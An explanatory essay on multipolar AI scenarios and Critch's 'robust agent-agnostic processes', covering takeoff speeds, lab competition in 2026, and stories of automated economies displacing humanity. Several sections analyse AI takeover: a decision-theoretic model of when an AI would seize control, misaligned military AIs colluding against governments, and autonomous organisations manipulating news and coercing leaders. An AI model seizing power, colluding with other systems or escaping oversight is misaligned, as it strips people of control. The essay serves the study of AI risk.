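# Multipolar AI scenarios and robust agent-agnostic processes

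## One AI power or several

A multipolar AI scenario is a future in which several actors hold comparable, very powerful AI systems. In a unipolar scenario, one actor's AI is so far ahead that no rival can check it. Both terms come from research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss. Much of that research has dealt with a single AI system that escapes control, or a single group that uses such a system to take over. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) described a different danger. He told several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no person, company or machine is the main cause. Instead, a process among many actors, such as market competition, drives events and tends to end the same way whichever of them carry out its steps. Critch called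 this a robust agent-agnostic process.

Much earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the unipolar case a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton may contain any number of people and organisations with conflicting aims, as a democratic state does, provided that the agency at the top has final authority. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would eventually form one.

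The powers in a multipolar scenario can take different forms. Critch's stories include companies that hand their management over to software, countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons, and decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make deals and hold digital money without a human manager. The number of powers depends less on how many machines there are than on who directs them. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat an institution as a single party if it is organised tightly enough for an AI system to deal with it as it would with one person, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to tell when this is so. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a hundred thousand copies of its model for its own purposes is one power, while a hundred thousand AI agents that bargain for themselves might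 be many.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. More recent writers often count longer takeoffs as fast. Critch's fast economic story lasts a little over a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) recalls that the takeoff in the scenario *AI 2027* also goes from the full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. In this newer usage, a fast takeoff takes months and a slow one years or decades.

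Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

He expected the effort to jump at a point he called crossover, when the AI system begins to do most of the work of improving itself. From there each gain in ability would speed up the next. The reading-group summary expressed doubt that any project would reach crossover quickly, using Google as an example. If the company makes internet searches ten per cent faster, and its staff spend half a per cent of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak would take a very long time to have a significant effect.

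In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that progress at the AI company Anthropic is about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters concluded that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows its development. In February two of them had found progress running at only about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, so their expectations changed considerably in nine months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now considers a takeover by AI systems possible within six to twelve months, but that many sceptics remain.

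How fast AI takes off and how many actors end up with it are separate matters. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith was careful about this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines a concentrated takeoff as one that leaves a single actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else, and notes that a takeoff can be fast without being concentrated. That gives four combinations:

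| | Slow takeoff (years or decades) | Fast takeoff (months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unipolar** | After a series of crises, states hand authority step by step to a world government, which controls the strongest AI. | One company's AI improves so quickly that the company can stop all rivals from catching up. |
| **Multipolar** | Companies automate one department after another until they trade mainly with one another. | Self-running software organisations go from first release to control of mines and factories within a year. |

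Critch left the unipolar half of a similar table empty because he was writing about multipolar scenarios. The two unipolar examples here adapt Bostrom's remarks on how a singleton could form.

### Whom an AI system serves

An AI system is intent aligned if it tries to do what its owner or user wants. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, distinguishes this from impact alignment, which requires the system to succeed. A tax program that tries to produce a correct return but makes an arithmetic mistake is intent aligned but not impact aligned. Both concepts describe the system's relation to one particular person or institution and leave out its effects on everyone else, so a system that faithfully pursues its owner's interests may well harm other people.

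With one owner and one AI system, this gap can look minor. Critch and Krueger call that arrangement single/single delegation and doubt that it would last once the system was powerful. Outsiders would want a share in the system. Its makers might disagree over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. They would also have good commercial reasons to sell copies, and other laboratories would have reasons to replicate the system. The result is multi/multi delegation, in which many owners are served by many AI systems that interact with one another.

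Trouble can then arise from the way separate projects interact. In an example from Critch and Krueger, one group deploys an AI system that manages machine-learning work and is controllable because it lacks a key ability. Around the same time, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability. The deployed system learns of the algorithm and uses it, creating a combination that neither group built or tested, and nobody can stop the system any more.

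The risk grows with the number of AI operations. Critch imagines a million of them, any of which could cause a catastrophe. To be just 55 per cent sure that none will, we would have to be 99.99994 per cent sure of each. A safety level that would satisfy almost any single owner can therefore be far too low for a society with a million owners. This calculation treats the operations as independent, which real ones would not quite be.

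### Why sensible choices can leave everyone worse off

So far the harm has come from oversight or bad luck, but it can also come from actors who fully understand their situation. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to release a new AI system. If both pay for thorough safety tests, each earns 10. A company that skips the tests saves 4 but exposes both companies to accidents and public anger, at an expected cost of 3 to each. The numbers are invented, and only the order of the resulting payoffs matters.

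| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 11 |
| **A skips the tests** | A earns 11, B earns 7 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A earns 1 more by skipping testing, whether B tests (11 rather than 10) or skips (8 rather than 7). The same holds for B, so both skip and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested.

This is a collective action problem, in which each actor's best choice, given the others' choices, leaves all of them worse off than an agreement would. The only equilibrium in the table, a combination of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own, is for both companies to skip the tests. Both would be better off if both tested, but that outcome is unstable because either company can gain an extra 1 by skipping. Even if both managers understand this, they can still end up skipping the tests.

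Adding companies makes the loss larger without reducing each company's incentive to skip. If *n* companies all skip, and each exposes every company to a loss of 3, each ends up with 14 − 3*n*, which is 8 for two companies and −1 for five. Each company still gains 1 by skipping.

Carlsmith describes the same structure, in which deploying a risky AI system can be rational for the actor that does it but very bad for society, because most of the harm falls on others, as with burning coal. He says that, unlike climate change, a bad enough AI failure would hit the decision-makers themselves, perhaps at once. The table accounts for this by having each company bear part of the damage it causes. Skipping still benefits a company as long as its share of the damage is smaller than the saving.

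If an AI system with perfect intent alignment runs each company and the owners want profit, each system will work out that skipping is more profitable, and skip. Intent alignment by itself changes nothing in the table. The systems might help the owners negotiate a way out, but how much that would achieve is one of the main disputes about Critch's argument.

A fine of 2 for skipping the tests would remove the trap, because it turns the gain of 1 from skipping into a loss of 1 and makes "both test" the only equilibrium. Carlsmith points to the drug industry, where companies compete hard and gain a good deal from being first, yet there is no obvious race to the bottom on safety. He suggests that regulation, legal liability and market forces may have made carelessness expensive enough there. He is generally wary of moving from game-theoretical models to "the concrete mess of social and political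 reality", with good reason, since a table like the one above shows that a trap is possible but not how common it is.

No authority stands above states to fine them. Bostrom saw this as the chief attraction of a singleton, which could end arms races and other contests that independent powers may be unable to stop. But a singleton that turns bad takes the whole of civilisation with it. In a world of many states, a ruinous state loses out to its rivals, its people can leave, and others can learn from its mistakes. States can also sometimes reach an agreement without a ruler. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage.

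### Losing control to many systems

Carlsmith argues that a multipolar world could still undergo an AI takeover, even if rival systems hold one another in check. His concern is whether humans as a group permanently lose their power, and many AI systems can bring that about as well as one. He compares the position of chimpanzees, who have no say even though "no single human or human institution rules the world". Humans compete and even fight wars with one another, but this doesn't return any power to the chimpanzees.

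However, his own scenario depends on misaligned systems. He calls the human position tenuous if nearly all of the most capable AI systems seek power in ways their makers never intended and those systems drive most scientific and economic growth. Better alignment would remove the first condition, but Critch doubts that aligning each system with its owner would be enough.

### How the question arose

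The word "multipolar" entered the AI debate largely through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter on such scenarios but devotes far more space to a single dominant system. The economist Robin Hanson was already arguing that many competing actors were the more likely outcome. A very broad definition later took hold on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the term as any future in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which would include futures where AI never becomes very powerful.

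Critch came to the subject by considering how many owners AI systems would have. After the 2020 report with Krueger, he rated ten areas of AI research by how much they would help humanity survive advanced AI. He gave 1 point out of 10 to preference learning, which teaches one system what one person wants. He gave 8 to work on holding the makers and users of AI accountable, the only area on his list concerned with many people and many systems at once. He did not dismiss work on single systems, since he also gave 8 to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a single model. He called the scores entirely subjective. He said that about half his reason for writing was the worry that progress on aligning one system with one person would not keep humanity safe.

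That piece didn't explain how extinction would come about, and the 2021 essay was meant to provide an explanation. The two companies in the payoff table reach a result that neither wants, but their loss is modest and a regulator could repair it. Critch was concerned with whole societies, and with losses that no one would be left to repair. Can an outcome that nobody wants also happen on that scale without any single actor causing it?

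## What decides whether several AI powers persist

Critch's stories work only if several AI powers coexist long enough to compete. If one pulled so far ahead that it could stop the others, the contest would end in a singleton. The outcome depends on how fast a leader's advantage grows and how fast rivals can close the gap.

### How leads grow and shrink

A laboratory whose AI does AI research benefits from the feedback Bostrom described, in which each improvement speeds up the next. Selling its best model would give competitors part of this benefit, so a laboratory that wants to stay ahead has a reason not to release it. Anthropic had three unreleased models in the second half of 2026, according to a Chinese-language article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The latest, from November, scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A ranking of released products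 can therefore miss a laboratory's lead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted that publishing his company's internal measurements would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but he thought shared safety standards justified this.

Computing power widens leads too, since more chips allow larger training runs, more experiments and more AI researchers working at once. But it matters less than chip counts would suggest. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outsiders had tended to assume higher figures.

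Rivals can catch up in several ways, most of which cost less than repeating the leader's research. They can train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. They can build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can also hire the leader's staff, steal its files, and buy or rent chips they cannot make.

Automation may stop secrets from leaking through staff. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) follows Bostrom in arguing that the parts of an AI system, unlike human employees, have no separate interests that would lead them to leak its secrets. Wu adds that a stolen method can take a long time to adopt if it needs different equipment or a different design. Even so, Wu doubts that a leader would win outright, because rivals need only enough power to resist, and they can usually get that sooner than the leader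 can get enough to dominate. Chemists split the uranium atom in 1938 and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, but its head start did not give it control of the world.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose that all AI progress runs at *k* times its earlier pace and that one company trails another by *L* months. The follower will still reach the leader's present level in *L* months. The leader, however, covers more ground in that time than it used to, so the distance between them, counted in months of progress at the old pace, is

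gap = *k* × *L*

A lag of four months at *k* = 7 is worth 28 months at the old pace, which is well over two years.

The figure of 7 comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace gives a much smaller *k*. Another Chinese article, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), gives the exact figure as 1.9, for a composite of test scores since October 2025. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of 1.7 to AI alone.

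| Yardstick | *k* | Worth of a 4-month lag | Worth of a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss (Cotra and colleagues) | 7 | 28 months | 63 months |
| Anthropic's test scores (新智元) | 1.9 | 7.6 months | 17.1 months |
| Anthropic's progress, AI's share only (Lifland and colleagues) | 1.7 | 6.8 months | 15.3 months |

Despite the large numbers in the top row, a rival four months behind OpenAI is probably much less than 28 months behind in what its models can do. Twenty-eight months at the old pace amount to a drop of only about 0.05 in loss, and most of the improvement in those years came from sources other than lower loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, because OpenAI had made its gains after pretraining, chiefly by teaching models to reason (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). GPT-4o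 and o3 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that two indices built from test results show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss.

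It is also unclear whether the faster pace will last. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, so *k* = 7 would reflect a company catching up on its own backlog. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread its author still updates, makes a similar argument about test scores. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was late to the same technique. The cause of a speed-up matters for whether several powers persist, because a technique can spread to everyone, while a speed-up that comes from a company's own AI may compound before anyone can copy it.

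The formula also assumes that leader and follower speed up equally. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows each month by *k* − 1 months of progress at the old pace, which at *k* = 1.9 adds almost eleven months in a year. If the follower copies the leader, *L* shrinks. The formula also measures only research progress, which does not immediately give a company power over other people, because factories, power stations and armies take time to build even with excellent researchers.

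### The field in late 2026

The top American laboratories are close in capability. In June, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. The lead has also changed hands on the test scores that nostalgebraist examined. OpenAI dominated after its progress accelerated in 2024, until Anthropic's progress later accelerated too and it caught up and took the lead.

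Chinese companies are somewhat further back and make many of the best open-weight models. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among a run of striking releases. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. He attributes China's closeness to three American sources: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used for distillation. In November the US government and the American laboratories moved to block all three.

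The US government tightened its restrictions to limit Chinese access to AI computing power rented from data centres abroad. Nvidia then stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a digest of press reports, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Some chips evidently get past controls of this kind. The same digest relays a Bloomberg report that advanced Nvidia chips the US had never approved for export to China had reached at least two Chinese data centres.

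It is hard to tell from outside how much computing power China would have without foreign chips, so the research group Epoch AI studied satellite images of one of the country's largest AI data centres, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much electricity the computers could draw, and used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips probably filled the racks. They estimated that the campus has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

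The two countries differ far less in total data-centre capacity than these two buildings do. Everlyn and colleagues put China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts and America's at 56. But chips limit China more than buildings or electricity do. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much high-speed memory as China can supply in 2028. Huawei would then have about as much memory as Nvidia, but its chips would provide only about 11 per cent as much computing power, because Nvidia's will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory.

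A change in American policy could undo much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China's survival as a separate AI power therefore depends partly on decisions in Washington. Chinese companies stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power, which also suggests that copying and rented chips helped them considerably, and the November measures will test that.

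They may not have long to adapt. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that it will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching today's level of AI-driven acceleration by November at under 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues add that if an American company soon trained an AI that surpassed the best human AI researchers, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and might even steal the finished model. Stealing the model would immediately eliminate China's lag, although China would still have fewer chips on which to run copies.

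### How few people might end up in control

Even if the laboratories stay close, political power could end up in very few hands. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so it excludes takeovers by AI itself. It combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and it comes with wide ranges.

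Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger coming and has the means to stop it. This protection is weaker if the company keeps its best models secret or the government is its partner.

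The remaining 77 per cent is not the chance of a multipolar world, because two dozen rulers could run several rival states and a democratic world government would be a singleton. But exclusive access to the strongest AI makes both a coup and a singleton easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) therefore recommends empowering several actors to prevent anyone from using AI to seize power.

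### Are several powers safer than one?

The hopeful view of a world with several AI powers rests on the idea that rivals will stop any one of them from going too far. Wu applies this even to a world that AI systems already rule. An AI that exterminated humanity would gain strength from doing so, so its rivals would have a selfish reason to interfere, whereas nobody could interfere with a single ruling AI.

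A model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, helps to show how strong the check must be, although he built it for a single AI. The system earns a reward *r* in each period, values each later period at a fraction *γ* of the one before, and runs a risk *p* in each period that humans shut it down. Taking over costs *C* once and removes the risk. The two choices are worth

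leave humans in charge: *r* ÷ (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

take over: *γr* ÷ (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, leaving humans in charge is worth about 50*r* and taking over is worth 99*r* − *C*. An AI indifferent to human welfare would therefore take over unless *C* exceeded about 49*r*. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a rival might defeat the attempt, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, then even with *C* = 0 the attempt is worth only 99*r* times its chance of success. That falls below 50*r* once the rival would win about half the time. To deter such an attempt, the rival has to be nearly an equal and willing to intervene.

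A misaligned AI system might prefer to join a rival system against humans. Saklakov notes that two such systems could cooperate in this way or compete with each other, and he leaves open which they would do. Cotra describes a future in which every country's military depends on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might disempower both governments together, even without sharing a goal. Wu's argument fails in this case because the rivals can divide the gains, so neither falls behind. To collude, the systems would have to communicate, or at least predict each other, and trust the bargain. Similar training might make that easier.

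Several powers also mean several chances for something to go wrong, as with Critch's million AI operations. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If a single loss of control is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If all five must fail, it is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. A lone power would face a 10 per cent risk. The relevant figure depends on the harm. One escaped system might be enough to release an engineered virus, while a system trying to take over the world would have to overcome the other four powers. Both calculations assume that the failures are independent. If all five powers relied on the same flawed training method and failed together, the risk would be 10 per cent in either case. Rivalry could also make each power hurry, raising its own risk above 10 per cent.

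War is possible among several armed powers but not under a stable singleton. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* weighs the likelihood of conflict and failed coordination against the benefits of having many different people in charge, who can make trades based on their moral differences and perhaps reflect better. Considering only those factors, it puts the best number of powerholders at roughly ten thousand to a million. This is the number of people who share power, so a single well-run world state could meet it but a handful of rival autocracies would not.

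The case for several powers is therefore strongest when the threat is a single actor trying to seize control, provided that the others are close behind, notice in time and would lose if it succeeded. The case is weak for harms that any one power can cause alone. It is also weak when no actor is trying to seize control, because rivals then have no takeover to stop. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined example in which competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Each system does its job, but hundreds of people go without dinner while restaurants listed as full have empty tables.

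## Processes that run whoever takes part

In the imagined San Francisco restaurant problem, replacing one company's reservation system with a rival's would not get anyone a table, because the same restaurants would still be listed as full and the new system's users would gain from the same phantom bookings. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He distinguishes robustness from agent-agnosticism with another example, in which a group of people walk to a restaurant together.

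If one of the walkers gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The process is robust because it corrects such disturbances. People also drift between the front and the back of the group, and whoever is in front chooses the way while the others follow. This makes the process agent-agnostic, meaning that the roles of leader and follower stay the same while different people fill them.

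A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. A guided tour is robust, because the guide rounds up anyone who strays, but it isn't agent-agnostic, because it ends if the guide goes home. The game in which children whisper a message down a line is agent-agnostic, since any child can stand in any place. It isn't robust, because nobody corrects mistakes and one mumbled word changes the final message.

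A process is "robust" in this sense if it is hard to divert, whether or not it is safe. Engineers usually use the word as praise, and Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be better. He says some of these processes are good. Organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents depend on many of them, and he endorses a proposal for a competitive market in AI regulation because it could become another.

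Critch points out that if you want to keep one person on the walk away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. He suspects that some routes to extinction are similar, so that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, and might be harder than changing the structure around it. The analogy makes changing the structure look easier than it is. Friends on a walk can hear one another and want to stay together, whereas rival companies often don't know what the others are doing, and competition law limits what they may agree on.

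### What keeps a process on course

Critch argues that a robust process probably has a control loop behind it, a feedback that brings the process back on course after a disturbance. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when the room cools. Someone chose the thermostat's target temperature, but a market's control loop can speed up production as a whole without anyone choosing that as a target. A company that produces more slowly than its rivals loses customers and investment until it speeds up or closes. Critch thinks this pressure steadily removes slower ways of producing things, which may come to include human labour. He advises against thinking of the process as an agent with its own aims.

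The same kind of loop may shape AI systems themselves. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), competition between laboratories and between countries produces stronger AI and also selects for more autonomous, and therefore more dangerous, systems.

A small calculation shows how strong such a loop has to be. Let *R* be the output of automated companies divided by the output of all the others, and suppose that automation gives companies a yearly growth advantage *s*. After *t* years,

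*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × (1 + *s*)^*t*

The values of *s* below are invented.

| Yearly advantage *s* | Time for automated companies to go from 1% to 99% of output | Time to recover from a setback that halves *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 464 years | 35 years |
| 10% | 96 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 23 years | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 13 years | 1 year |

The formula does not depend on which companies automate. A scandal or a temporary ban delays the outcome but does not change it. One company's refusal to automate also has little effect. If a company with 10% of the market refuses while all the others automate, then at *s* = 10% its share falls to about 4% after ten years and under 2% after twenty.

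But the table also shows that a process can be robust and still be slow. At an advantage of 2 per cent, a society would have centuries to stop it. The advantage can also change. A tax on automation would lower *s*, as would customers who prefer to deal with people, and if *s* fell below zero the process would reverse. One reviewer of Critch's essay found its assumptions unconvincing on this point, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. However, real companies copy successful rivals, which would make automation spread faster than the formula predicts.

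### The Production Web

Critch's main story shows this loop working on a whole economy. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies turn it into management assistants, which study a company's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even resolve conflicts. The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive, while companies that hold back fall behind.

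The most automated companies negotiate faster and can handle more deals, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to form a small economy, along with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they supply everything they need and could keep operating if every company outside the web closed. One of them then develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous payoffs.

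Meanwhile, everyone enjoys plentiful cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks, and auditors can no longer trace their payments. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts do little to help because antitrust law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to please humans. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies.

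The story explains the pressure to automate much better than it explains the ending. Losing a market can put people out of work, but something more is needed to explain why a company would use up the air its own shareholders breathe. Critch says the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters trained to produce good business practices. Critics reply that such systems are misaligned with their owners, which would make the story about bad alignment after all.

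Critch later restated the danger as "industrial dehumanization". In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he describes a gradual automation of industries that together can sustain an economy without humans. In his personal judgement, there was a 44 per cent chance of this happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

### Changing the cast

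Critch tells the story four times, changing who carries out the steps, to show that the result doesn't depend on particular actors.

| Version | How it starts | What banks and governments do | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers first | Software replaces managers, then engineers | Banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of payments | Years |
| Engineers first | Software replaces engineers, then managers | The same | Years |
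| Banks adapt | Software replaces managers, then engineers | Banks automate, and regulators demand detailed reports | Years |
| Autonomous organisations | Bargaining software makes deals for itself | Governments react slowly, because the newcomers seem to do good | A little over a year |

In every version, whoever automates more gains an advantage, humans lose control, and humanity dies out. Automating engineers before managers makes little difference, because companies use a coding assistant to write negotiation software and end up with the same network of automated trade.

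The version in which banks adapt is a harder test, because institutions that could have stopped the process respond sensibly. Some banks automate to keep up with the flow of payments. Regulators require companies to report what they spend and how it will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs too or lose influence, through the same loop that defeated slow companies. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The result assumes that countries can't agree on common rules.

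The fast version starts with a fictional company, CoinMart, which wants people to trade in its new digital currency. It releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations. Five of these exist after 30 days and dozens after 60. They buy computing power, improve their bargaining and run anonymous news sites, where they leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Later in the first year, one of the organisations hires about 100,000 carpenters and builds 10,000 free houses a day. Once robots replace the carpenters, it builds 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might object receive cars and yachts.

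In the second year, three of these organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory produces five more a day until its resources run out. If materials were unlimited, one factory would become more than 60 million within ten days. Materials are limited, and in Critch's story the expansion takes months.

This last version passes the substitution test less clearly than the others. The autonomous organisations manipulate the news, and they broker a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons after armed drones visit some of the leaders who must agree to it. The three largest divide the planet among themselves to avoid a conflict. Competition still drives them to expand, but a few powerful systems are now pursuing plans of their own, and stopping those systems might well save everyone.

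The four versions illustrate Critch's claim but don't test it, because he wrote them all and chose their endings. He applies the same method to war, taking a story in which mutual deterrence goes wrong and replacing its automated systems with humans.

### Two explanations of one disaster

Critch compares two explanations a historian could give if one of these stories came true, and derives a remedy from each.

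| | Explanation by agents | Explanation by process |
|---|---|---|
| What destroyed humanity | The combined behaviour of many actors, each of which played a significant part, though none was the main cause | Pressure to increase production, which gradually excluded humans from control and then from existence |
| What to do about it | Make sure that all the actors have strong enough preferences against marginalising or killing humans | Reduce the pressure to a tolerable level, and introduce ways of interacting that are demonstrably more cooperative |

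Critch compares the pair to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other, and thinks both remedies are arguably necessary. In terms of the formula, the agent remedy changes what companies are willing to do, while the process remedy lowers *s*. The process remedy is much less developed. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in any industry, or what would convince its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

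Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained it further in comments under the name tkgilbert. He uses "agent-agnostic" to describe situations where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. In his account, the actions of any one company are therefore not enough to explain why a market fails. One should also ask whether the market has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether there are unions.

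Gilbert expects multipolar failure to come mainly from particular kinds of market failure, and concludes that governments may need new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. This is in tension with Critch's wish for less competitive pressure, because breaking up a monopoly creates more competitors, and competition law can stop companies from agreeing to slow down. Antitrust would help if it kept companies too weak to capture their regulators but could do harm if it made them race harder, so people who agree on the process may still disagree on the remedy.

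Under Critch's definition, explaining a disaster by its process doesn't imply that nobody was to blame. If ten managers would all have made the same reckless decision, replacing one of them would not have helped, but the one who made it was still reckless. The word "structural" does suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, as Rohin Shah observed in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, whereas people who call the 737 MAX crashes accidents do blame Boeing.

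Shared responsibility does not make a process agent-agnostic either. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of harms that AI could do to whole societies, puts a harm under "diffusion of responsibility" if no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. Suppose that a dangerous system needs parts from ten companies, and no one else can make any of those parts. None of the companies would be solely responsible, but any one could stop the system by withdrawing, so the process would depend heavily on who took part.

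### Relatives of the idea

Much of this was familiar before 2021, and Critch lists several earlier ideas. One is the "ascended economy", which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, each time for good business reasons, and an automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the company no longer serves any human purpose.

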